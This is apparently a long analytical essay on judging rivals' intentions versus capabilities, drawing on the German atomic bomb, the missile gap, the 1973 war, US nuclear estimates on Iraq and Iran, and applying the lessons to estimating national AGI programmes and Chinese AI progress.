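By mid-1988 President Reagan had decided, largely from his meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, that Soviet intentions had changed. The US intelligence agencies treated Gorbachev's arms control proposals as tactics and continued to judge Soviet intentions by Soviet weapons programmes. They did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, did not revise his while in office. A strict Bayesian would expect concessions that gave up as much as Gorbachev's did to change everyone's view at least a little.

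Yarhi-Milo does not judge who was right, because she says she would first have to establish what the German and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions to be. That is a large omission for anyone who wants to know which evidence to trust, and her cases only partly make up for it. Reagan's trust in his own impressions looks wise in hindsight. But Neville Chamberlain also trusted his own impressions in September 1938, when he met Hitler and thought him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

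The British Chiefs of Staff, who relied on counting, also went wrong. They reasoned that Germany would not risk war with Britain until its forces were ready, and in April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942. The two countries were at war by September 1939. The German army may well have been less ready than its generals wished, but Hitler took a risk that the Chiefs of Staff thought he would avoid.

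She also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. The agencies used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces, then used the projected forces as evidence of Soviet intentions.

Her evidence is limited to three cases of democracies judging dictatorships, because the records of dictatorships do not show well enough how their leaders and analysts reasoned. In Britain, the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff may have counted weapons simply because that was their job. Still, if the pattern holds for AI, an intelligence service that counts a rival's chips will tend to infer the rival's plans from that count, while a president will tend to infer them from the most recent summit. She did not find in either Cold War case that American leaders used the agencies' joint estimates to decide what Moscow intended.

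### The German atomic bomb, 1939–45

The Allied scientists who feared a German atomic bomb had less evidence than Carter or Reagan had. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, many of them believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead.

There was also good material evidence that the Germans were working on a reactor. HistoryNet recounts that they quickly rebuilt a Norwegian heavy water plant after Allied commandos and bombers had damaged it. According to The New York Review of Books, the only use anyone could think of for the heavy water Germany was accumulating was to cause a chain reaction in uranium. A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb, but a state may want one only to produce power.

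The belief that Germany had a bomb programme came mostly from respect for German science. On 22 June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of US wartime research. He argued that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no access to intelligence on German work. He took the American timetable, gave the Germans an earlier start and assumed that they had also decided to build a bomb. His fear seems to have been sincere, but it also supported his request to speed up his own project.

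The Germans had decided the other way a few months earlier. In December 1941, with its army in trouble in Russia, Germany ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a 2024 book by the historian Mark Walker, describes the review of uranium research that followed. The review found that Germany could not make atomic bombs in time to affect the outcome of the war, and Army Ordnance handed the project to the civilian Reich Research Council.

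*How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) examines the report that Army Ordnance prepared for a review conference in February 1942. The report's introduction and conclusion describe "element 94", now called plutonium, favourably as a possible explosive. The technical chapters, based on about 140 secret papers, show that nobody had done anything to pursue it. An Allied spy who had photographed only the opening pages would have had apparent proof of a bomb programme.

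In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports that the scientists told Speer a bomb was possible in principle but unrealistic in the time available. On this account, Heisenberg asked for modest funding and got it, and the meeting only confirmed the project's already low priority. Walker describes Speer's support as strong. The spending figures help reconcile the two descriptions. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole wartime nuclear programme, against 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. The V-2 spending shows that Germany could find very large resources for a new weapon when its leaders decided to build one.

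The German and American nuclear projects had similar capabilities in 1942. By about the middle of the year, Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Enrico Fermi's in Chicago had each built an experimental pile that multiplied neutrons, though neither could sustain a chain reaction. Walker also judges the two projects comparable until that summer. An observer who measured only scientific progress could not have told which government was about to build factories. The American project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 two years later. The Germans made about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal in the entire war, too little to fill the Americans' second-generation test reactor.

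Popp and colleagues think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb even if its leaders had wanted one, because separating the explosive isotope took two thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and labour. A few plutonium bombs might just have been possible by 1944 if an all-out programme had begun by about mid-1940. German physicists could have worked out the necessary theory, but nobody did or was ordered to. In Britain, by contrast, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a short memorandum in early 1940 explaining how a bomb would work, which gave the British government something to decide on. By 1942 Germany had plenty of scientific talent but lacked the specific knowledge and the time to build a bomb.

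Historians still disagree about German intentions, even with access to the secret reports and recordings of the scientists' private conversations. Walker says that whether the physicists tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. The Nazi state never made the enormous industrial effort a bomb required, but in his view the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply, saying that Germany never started a bomb programme, so there was none to fail. Much of this disagreement is about the scientists, and the two sides are close on the state's intention, which mattered most to the Allies.

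#### What the Allies could have known

Some Allied scientists drew better conclusions from published journals. About 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared in Germany during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed most. Peierls surveyed this literature for the first few years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, head of the Los Alamos laboratory, noticed a newly published German paper on uranium that, if genuine, suggested the Germans were far behind. He warned that it might be a deception.

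The journals were informative because physicists on a crash programme would have had less time to study cosmic rays and less freedom to publish. A gap in publication could likewise be evidence of a programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany was making no real progress towards an atomic bomb. It could trace Werner Heisenberg's movements too easily for someone leading a major weapons project, and it saw no sign of large factories. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but that he could not accept this as final while definite possibilities remained. The Americans had learned from their own project that making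 bombs took vast sites and enormous amounts of electricity, so the failure to find anything similar in Germany was stronger evidence against a German bomb than it would have been in 1942. But Groves thought the Germans might save time by using forced labour and ignoring safety.

Groves also set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies into Europe to look for evidence of German nuclear work. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had placed several nuclear physicists at the university. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, found a large collection of their papers. By the end of the month he had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the Allies captured the remaining scientists and materials in the spring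 of 1945.

The Germans made the opposite mistake about the Americans. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes conversations that British officers secretly recorded at Farm Hall, the country house where ten German scientists were interned. When the news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When told it had not, he said the weapon had nothing to do with atoms. He apparently assumed that the Americans could not have done what he had judged out of reach, whereas Compton had assumed that the Germans would succeed because the Americans expected to.

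#### Whether the overestimate was reasonable

The usual defence of the Allies is that a German bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified the Manhattan Project. This argument is convincing for 1942, when the two projects were at a similar stage, the Allies had few sources in Germany, and waiting for better evidence might have meant acting too late.

But this is a defence of the decision to build, which a government could justify as a precaution without believing that the Germans were probably building too. In his memorandum, Compton turned a possibility that deserved precautions into a forecast with a date. The defence also weakens with time. By June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was describing the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense, yet the work continued at full speed.

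The effects of the error are hard to separate from the rest of the war. Fear of a German bomb helped to start a project that cost about $2 billion, but the United States might have built the bomb anyway. Commandos and Norwegian civilians died in the campaign against German heavy water. Scientists had begun the weapon as a deterrent against Hitler, but the United States used it against Japan, which had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 once it was clear that there was no race with Germany. People who compare AGI to the atomic bomb usually have the American success in mind, but the comparison should also include the mistaken estimate that helped to start the project.

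### The missile gap, 1957–61

The Allies had been unsure what Germany could do, but during the missile gap there was no doubt about the Soviet Union's basic capability. It tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the R-7, in August 1957, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts had to judge how many ICBMs it would build and deploy.

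Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and in November 1959 he claimed that a single plant had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. Declassified US National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' joint written judgements, show how the forecasts changed.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers | Date the figure applied to |
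|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes | Between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100, then 500 | 1960, then 1961 or at latest 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | From 50 (Army and Navy) to 200 (Air Force) | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | September 1961 |

In September 1961 the Soviet Union had four operational ICBM launchers, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, besides its test pads in Kazakhstan. The United States had several dozen ICBMs.

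The August 1958 figures described how many ICBMs Soviet industry could produce. They may have been roughly right about capability, but nobody can test them because the Soviet Union never tried to build that many. The R-7 ICBM was a poor weapon. It needed a huge launch site and hours of preparation, and its liquid oxygen boiled away after fuelling. Khrushchev chose to wait for a better ICBM and meanwhile build medium-range missiles that could reach Europe. American readers who took the 1958 figures as a forecast assumed that he would build as many ICBMs as he could.

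In January 1960 the US defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that earlier intelligence estimates had dealt with theoretical Soviet capability, while the new ones showed what the Soviet Union would probably do. Critics, including Senator Stuart Symington, turned the old rule "plan against capabilities" into a campaign issue, accusing the administration of making the threat look smaller by guessing at Soviet intentions.

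Yet the new figures were also far too high. An estimate of 140–200 missiles for mid-1961 was at least 35 times the real number. The agencies had no good source on Soviet plans, so they worked out what a sensible Soviet government would want, such as enough missiles to threaten American bomber bases, and assumed it was building them. Estimating what the Soviets would build, rather than what they could build, did little good without new evidence of their intentions.

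Better evidence of deployment finally settled the dispute over Soviet ICBMs. U-2 spy planes had found no ICBM sites away from the test range, but they had photographed only part of the country, so the Air Force could argue that the missiles were somewhere else. The first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite flew in August 1960, and by September 1961 Corona's pictures covered enough of the likely sites that the absence of missiles in them was informative. Large missile sites took long enough to build that counting them gave a fair idea of what Khrushchev could do in the next year or so, although the pictures could not show what he had decided to do.

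The error had political and military consequences. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and early in 1961 he sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It would certainly have built many without the scare, so nobody can say how many more it built because of the mistake. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, publicly described American nuclear superiority. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to correct this imbalance.

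Khrushchev's bluff worked for a time because it exaggerated something real. His words expressed a sincere wish for the Soviet Union to be seen as an equal but, as Bick and Potter would expect, they were no guide to how many missiles it had.

### Israel in 1973

Israeli military intelligence made the opposite error. It knew the Egyptian army well, including its bridging equipment and its exercises in crossing the Suez Canal. It concluded from what Egypt lacked that Egypt would not start a war until its air force could strike deep into Israel, above all at the main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this view "the conception". Analysts came to believe that Egypt would wait until it had long-range aircraft, or Scud missiles that could threaten Israeli cities.

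Israeli intelligence inferred that Egypt would not go to war until it could destroy the Israeli air force on the ground. This was reasonable at first. It rested partly on information from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of the former president Gamal Abdel Nasser, and it reflected what Egyptian leaders believed at the time. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his generals that Egypt would fight with what it had, and he dismissed the war minister, who had objected. Sadat no longer planned to defeat Israel or retake all of Sinai. The army would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, and so force a diplomatic settlement. Egypt could do this without first destroying the Israeli air force on the ground.

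The Israeli analysts were right that Egypt could not win a full-scale war, but wrong to conclude that it would not start a smaller one. They had measured Egypt's capability against an aim that Sadat had given up. An accurate list of a rival's weapons can mislead an analyst who misjudges what the rival wants to achieve.

By 5 October 1973 there was a lot of evidence that an attack was coming. Aerial photographs showed heavy reinforcement along the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. In that day's assessment, Israeli military intelligence acknowledged that the Egyptian deployment looked offensive but explained the troop movements as an exercise. It rated the probability of war as low because it saw no change in Egypt's own view of the balance of forces. This fits well with Yarhi-Milo's account of intelligence services, since Israeli intelligence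 gave more weight to a judgement about the military balance than to what Egypt was visibly doing.

That night Marwan warned the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon on 6 October. Israel's defence depended on reservists and its plans assumed at least a day or two of warning, but mobilisation had begun only that morning. Fewer than 500 soldiers held the strongpoints along the canal when five Egyptian infantry divisions began to cross. The war killed more than 2,500 Israelis and several times as many Egyptians and Syrians. Earlier mobilisation would probably have reduced Israeli losses, though it is impossible to say by how much. It might also have led Sadat to postpone the attack.

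For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to conclude that a state without enough advanced chips for the largest training runs cannot be seriously pursuing AGI. Such a state might plan to use a different method, or have a more limited aim that would still harm its rivals. The conception also lasted because nobody set a date for checking whether its main condition was still true.

### Why these cases prove less than they seem to

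All three episodes are famous because the estimates were wrong. Historians, official inquiries and journalists have good reasons to study disasters, and few people write books about analysts who correctly predicted that nothing would happen. Suppose an agency gets 90 of 100 estimates right, and writers later examine eight of its failures and four of its successes. Two thirds of the published cases will be failures, so a reader who relied on them would badly underestimate the agency's accuracy.

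A correct warning can also be recorded as a false alarm if the response to it helps prevent the attack. In the spring of 1973 Israel received warnings of an Egyptian attack and put its forces on higher alert, against the advice of military intelligence, which thought war unlikely. No attack came. Military intelligence seemed to have been right, and its reputation rose only months before Egypt attacked that October. Sadat may have delayed for reasons of his own, or the alert may have helped to deter him in the spring.

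Even in the three failures, someone usually judged better than the rest. British intelligence was right about Germany by the end of 1943. The US Army and Navy gave the lowest missile forecast in August 1960, although it was still more than ten times too high. In May 1973 the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that a new Arab–Israeli war by autumn was becoming a better than even bet, but by October it too had stopped expecting one. These examples show that the evidence could support a better answer, but not that a policymaker could have known at the time whom to believe. When several agencies give different figures, one of them will be closest whether or not it reasoned well.

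The three episodes do not show how often analysts misjudge a rival's intentions from its capabilities, but they do show that particular inferences fail, and in which circumstances. Germany had excellent scientists and the Soviet Union had real expertise in rocketry, yet neither government had decided on the programme its rivals feared. Egypt was weak in the air, but Sadat had decided to attack. Telling analysts to be generally more alarmed, or less, would have improved some of these estimates and made the others worse.

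This problem affects Yarhi-Milo's study less, because she chose cases that varied in military balance and in the adversary's conduct, and did not select them for error. Three cases are still few, and all of them were periods of high tension in which leaders were arguing about the rival's aims. A fairer test of accuracy would score every estimate in a long series on the same question, including the routine ones, against what the rival was later found to have decided. Estimates of nuclear programmes, including those of Iraq and Iran, come closest to such a series.

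## Nuclear estimates that state capability and decision separately

Much of the equipment that makes fuel for nuclear power stations would also help a country make a bomb. Nuclear analysts have therefore repeatedly had to say both whether a state could build a weapon and whether it has decided to.

### Latency and hedging

A state has nuclear latency if it could build nuclear weapons but has not done so. *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* (Fuhrmann 2015) counts a state as latent once it has a plant that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, because getting one of these materials is the main requirement for a bomb. It lists 31 countries that reached this point between 1941 and 1992. Ten of them built nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any, and South Africa, which later dismantled its own. An analyst who predicted a bomb from latency alone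 would have been wrong in 21 of the 31 cases.

Japan is the standard example of latency without a bomb. Fuhrmann dates its latency from 1968. An analyst can be nearly certain that Japan could build a weapon and also confident that it has not decided to.

A state hedges when it deliberately maintains latency so that it can decide later whether to build a bomb. Its equipment may look the same as that of a state with latency but no such purpose. Fuhrmann points out that enrichment plants make economic sense only for a state that has, or intends to have, a large nuclear power industry, because others can import fuel more cheaply. Japan has such an industry, but Iran opened its first nuclear power station only in 2011, so Iran looks more like a hedger. The test is less reliable for ruling out hedging, since a state with many power stations may also want the option of a bomb.

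### How American analysts express doubt

US intelligence agencies also distinguish how likely something is from how well supported that judgement is. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for all the agencies, gives each likelihood term a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
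| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes the strength of the sources and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst who has tested a coin and found it fair can give heads an even chance with high confidence. An analyst who has never seen the coin might give the same odds with low confidence, and should revise them much faster after seeing some tosses. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Analysts should also state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and name the signs that would change their judgement.

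Researchers at the government's own National Intelligence University (2024) criticised the system in a paper released about five years after it was written. They complained that agencies define confidence levels differently and appear to choose "moderate" by default. They added that nobody can fully separate the likelihood and confidence scales, because both depend on the same evidence. For example, they considered it nonsensical to say that one country will almost certainly invade another and then report low confidence in that forecast. Sources on a rival's secret decisions are usually poor, so an honest analyst can seldom say "almost certainly" about those decisions.

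### Iraq, October 2002

In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They set out this view in the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), which the White House used to argue for war. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that it had not tried to rebuild the programme after 1991.

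The error stemmed from an earlier one. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 presidential inquiry's report, says that in November 1990 the agencies had found no formal, coordinated bomb programme in Iraq and expected no Iraqi weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone thought. They reasonably concluded that Saddam Hussein was good at concealment. In 1994 they agreed that his government was determined to rebuild the programme in secret, although they thought the rebuilding had not yet begun.

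By 1997 intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they had no firm evidence that the work had started. Without knowing when Iraq had decided or would decide to start, they could not turn this estimate of capability into a date. In 2002 most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted the work in about December 1998, when UN inspectors left. The inspectors' departure gave Iraq an opportunity, and analysts who thought they already knew its intention seem to have treated that opportunity as the start date.

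The main physical evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The tubes could have been used that way, but they had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would have said this with or without a nuclear programme, so by Bayes' rule the statement should hardly have changed the estimate. The WMD Commission found that analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove, and had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

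The Department of Energy judged that the tubes were probably not part of a nuclear programme, yet it still agreed that Iraq had a programme under way. The department had some other grounds, because Iraq had also tried to buy magnets and machine tools, but it reached its conclusion without the evidence that most agencies found compelling.

The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, separated the questions more fully. It believed Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons but did not think the purchases amounted to an integrated programme to get them. It also declined to estimate a completion date for work it could not see happening. Even INR probably overestimated Iraq in crediting it with a limited effort to maintain and acquire nuclear capabilities. Iraq's ability to restart enrichment had been decaying since 1991.

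The agencies' confidence levels did little to help readers. According to *Explaining Uncertainties*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, the agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear and other weapons programmes. They also had high confidence that "we are not detecting portions of these weapons programs", treating a gap in the evidence as a finding. Yet they had only moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could therefore have a weapon by the end of the decade. They did not explain what the levels meant.

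The commission blamed analysts for letting their suspicion of Iraq become a presumption, and for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. It did not blame them for the suspicion itself, since Saddam had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors, and only a handful of his advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop.

### Iran, November 2007

The agencies took a different approach to Iran, stating at the outset of the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007) that they did not assume the country intended to acquire nuclear weapons. They also explained their terms for likelihood and confidence.

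| Question | Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was Iran working on a weapon before autumn 2003? | Yes, military bodies were, under government direction | High |
| Did it stop? | Yes, it halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003 | High |
| How long did the halt last? | At least several years | High, but the Department of Energy and the council had only moderate confidence that the whole programme had stopped |
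| Why did it stop? | Mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure | High |
| Had work resumed by mid-2007? | No | Moderate |
| Did Iran intend in 2007 to develop nuclear weapons? | "We do not know" | None given |
| Was it keeping the option open? | Yes, at a minimum | Moderate to high |
| When could it have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon? | Probably between 2010 and 2015; late 2009 was possible but very unlikely | Moderate |
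| Could it eventually build a weapon if it decided to? | Yes | High |

The agencies were most confident about what Iran had done up to 2003 and what it could eventually do. They said they did not know what it currently intended, which is different from giving an even chance, because an even chance is an estimate. Their finding that Iran was keeping the option open gave policymakers a third possibility, hedging, besides building a bomb and giving up.

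In May 2005 the same agencies had said with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, recounts that a nearly final draft in June 2007 still contained much the same judgement. The agencies then received new intelligence, checked whether Iran might have planted it, and changed their view. Their timetable for an Iranian weapon hardly changed, since in 2005 they had already thought one unlikely before the early to middle 2010s. They had reversed a high-confidence judgement of intention but largely kept a judgement of capability in which they had only moderate confidence.

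In a footnote as important as the confidence levels, the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium, excluding Iran's declared enrichment. But Treverton explains that the supply of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, determines how quickly a state can build a bomb, because engineers understand weapon design well. Iran had stopped designing a weapon but was still openly enriching uranium, which takes longer.

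President George W. Bush declassified the main judgements in December 2007, and the opening clause about the halt got far more attention than the rest. Iran's president called the estimate a great victory, and Bush saw support for new sanctions fade in Europe, Russia and China. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained that the estimate had set back American efforts to contain Iran. Treverton thinks that the agencies did careful work but did not warn readers clearly enough about what the estimate left out. Policymakers wanted to know how worried they should be about all of Iran's nuclear activities, and the halt mattered less to that question than the headlines suggested.

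### What governments did about Iran

The agencies kept to their two findings for years. Treverton records that in January 2012 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress that Iran was keeping open the option of building a nuclear weapon, partly by improving its nuclear capabilities, but that he did not know whether it would eventually decide to build one.

Governments acted on Iran's capability. In 2006 the UN Security Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium and then imposed sanctions. The Bush administration continued to oppose enrichment after its own agencies reported that Iran had halted its weapons programme. In June 2025 the United States and Israel attacked three Iranian nuclear-related sites, and early in 2026 they launched a second war.

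Ynetnews' *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 US intelligence assessed that Iran's supreme leader was seeking a nuclear warhead that would fit on a long-range missile. If the report is accurate, the American finding on intention has changed. But "seeking" could mean that Khamenei wants a warhead, that he has ordered one, or that people are already working on one. In 2007 the agencies assumed in their estimate that Iran's leaders would keep broadly the same goals, and warned that they could not confidently predict a change.

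The attacks of June 2025 may have reduced Iran's capability, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about what remains. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* relays an Associated Press account of a confidential report in November 2026 by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Its inspectors had not visited the three sites since the attacks. The IAEA put Iran's stock at 972 pounds (about 441 kilograms) of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that a bomb needs. It did not know exactly where one enrichment plant was, or whether the plant held any nuclear material. Iran refuses to let inspections resume while the United States threatens to attack.

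JNS also reports that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, defined victory as Iran never having a nuclear weapon, whether for lack of money or lack of equipment. This aim does not require Iran's leaders to change what they want. In the same month, CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* cited sources who said Israel was worried about how fast Iran was rebuilding its missile factories and moving military and nuclear facilities underground. President Trump added, without giving evidence, that Iran might be seeking chemical or biological weapons. Iran's foreign ministry compared this with American claims about Iraq before 2003.

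### Whether to act on capability alone

The main argument for acting on capability is that warning may come too late. A government's warning time is the time a rival needs to build a weapon once it has decided to, minus the time outsiders need to notice the decision. If the rival needs four years to build a weapon and outsiders need one year to notice, they have three years to respond. If the rival already has the uranium and needs only six months, outsiders learn of the decision six months after the weapon exists, so even an accurate report that the rival has not decided gives them little reassurance.

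The Iranian record gives this argument some support. US agencies took about four years to detect the 2003 halt, and critics asked how long they would need to detect a restart. Treverton says the National Intelligence Council was not sure it would detect one quickly.

A government that acted on capability alone would have to treat Japan as it treats Iran, and none does. Governments use force against the capabilities of states whose intentions they already distrust. In the case of Iraq, analysts presumed the intention and had stopped testing that presumption.

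An attack may also bring about the decision it aims to prevent. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Iran was weighing benefits against drawbacks, not rushing to a weapon regardless of the consequences. It thought that pressure, combined with other ways for Iran to gain security and prestige, might extend the halt in Iran's weapons programme. It judged that only an Iranian political decision would plausibly keep Iran from eventually building a weapon, and that Iran could always reverse that decision. On this account, bombing can delay a weapon, but it may also persuade a state that is keeping its options open that restraint does not protect it.

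Force can also deter a state from building a bomb. Henry Kissinger suggested that Iran stopped work on a weapon in 2003 because American troops had just invaded two of its neighbours. The assessment that Ynetnews reported in July 2026 came after two rounds of attacks, which fits the idea that the attacks pushed Iran towards a bomb. But Iran also had a new supreme leader by then, and this one case cannot show whether the attacks or the change of leader mattered more.

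### How leaders judge a nuclear developer

Fuhrmann used statistics to investigate how leaders tell a state that wants a bomb from one that wants electricity. He considered three costly signals: a public promise to build nuclear weapons, ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and large investments in nuclear power. His alternative explanation was that leaders look at who is in charge of the state, and he expected them to distrust former rebels, whom they see as aggressive and ready to take risks.

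Scholars cannot observe leaders' beliefs directly, so he used military disputes as a substitute. He reasoned that leaders who think a latent state wants a bomb are more likely to threaten or attack it. His data cover 1945 to 2000 and pair each latent state that had not openly tested a weapon with its neighbours and the major powers, year by year. The main analysis has 9,857 observations.

In simple comparisons, all four factors seemed to matter. Latent states were about twice as likely to be the target of a dispute after promising to build a bomb, and three times as likely when a former rebel led them. Treaty members were about 40 per cent less likely to be targets, and states with large investments in nuclear power were nearly 30 per cent less likely. When Fuhrmann controlled for military power, distance, trade, democracy, past conflict and other factors, only rebel experience remained statistically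 significant. It raised the probability of a dispute by 67 per cent. He concludes that costly signals do not seem to influence what states believe about a nuclear developer's aims. The rebel result is consistent with Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders rely heavily on their impressions of other leaders.

His figures do not support quite so strong a conclusion. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of a promise to build a bomb runs from cutting the odds of a dispute by about a fifth to more than doubling them. The treaty result is similarly imprecise. The study finds no clear effect from these signals, but does not rule one out. A government may also believe a signal but respond with sanctions, or hold back for fear of driving a latent state to build. And former rebels may attract more disputes because they are more aggressive, as other work by Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz suggests,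 although this study does control for a state's recent aggression.

The study's analysis of established rivals is the closest comparison to the United States and China. In that analysis, even rebel experience is no longer statistically significant. But the analysis has only 855 observations, and its margin of error includes the effect found in the full sample, so the effect may still exist among rivals.

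### How far the comparison with AGI holds

Nuclear inspectors can weigh a state's uranium and measure how far it has been enriched. Iran's power station at Bushehr uses uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, so a stock at 60 per cent rules out many innocent explanations. Analysts can count AI chips, with some difficulty, but chips have no property like enrichment level that would help rule out innocent uses. There is also no agreed method for building AGI, so analysts cannot say with high confidence that any state could eventually build it if it decided to, as the agencies said of Iran and nuclear weapons.

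Turning fissile material into a weapon is also a separate step from producing it. Iran's halt in 2003 was meaningful because its engineers had been designing a weapon and could stop. In AI, a training run for a commercial product and one intended to produce AGI may be identical in chips, data and staff, and differ only in what the developers hope to get from them.

A state might reach AGI without deciding to. No country gets an atomic bomb as a by-product of running power stations, so a correct finding that a state has not decided to build one is reassuring for as long as it stays true. But a company trying only to improve its product might train a system that meets some definitions of AGI before its government has considered the matter. Conversely, a government that has ordered its laboratories to build AGI may wait indefinitely if nobody finds out how.

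Latency is less stable in AI than in nuclear weapons. For half a century, Japan could leave open whether to build a bomb without losing the ability to build one. A state with enough chips to train a leading model today may not have enough in two or three years, because leading models will need more of them, so hedging would require it to keep buying chips. Warning time could also be very short if a final training run took only months. Advocates of disabling a rival's AI projects could then use the same argument for early action as those who wanted to strike Iran.

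Analysts of AGI programmes can borrow the form of a nuclear estimate more easily than its content. In an invented example, they might write that State X could probably train a model as good as today's best within 18 months. In a separate sentence, they would report moderate confidence in that estimate, because they cannot count the state's smuggled chips. They would add that they do not know whether its leaders have decided to pursue AGI. They would also state their assumption that present training methods can lead to AGI, and warn that the 18-month figure is little guide to AGI if that assumption is wrong.

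They would also have to define an "AGI programme", which is harder than defining a nuclear weapons programme. If they count only projects under state direction, they may repeat the problem with the Iranian footnote, reporting that no programme exists while commercial laboratories continue most of the work. If they include commercial laboratories, every country with a large AI developer will count as having an AGI programme, and the finding will no longer be evidence of what its government has decided.

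## Measurements of what China could build

Researchers outside government publish a good deal about China's AI models, chips and data centres. They often conflate three quantities: how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, how much compute China has, and how fast China could advance if a single project could use all of that compute.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American developers have made every leading model on this index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, set by OpenAI's GPT-6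 Astra.

Epoch AI also estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This figure often appears in arguments about China, but it would leave out a Chinese model that its developer kept closed and include an American one that anyone could download. The average gap in score over the same period was 8 points. Epoch AI's figures show the leading score rising by about 14 points a year, so 8 points should correspond to nearly seven months, not four.

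Part of the explanation may be that progress comes in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to date a trailing model: by the next leading model above its score, by the next one below, or by smooth lines fitted to both series. The three methods give different lags for the same models.

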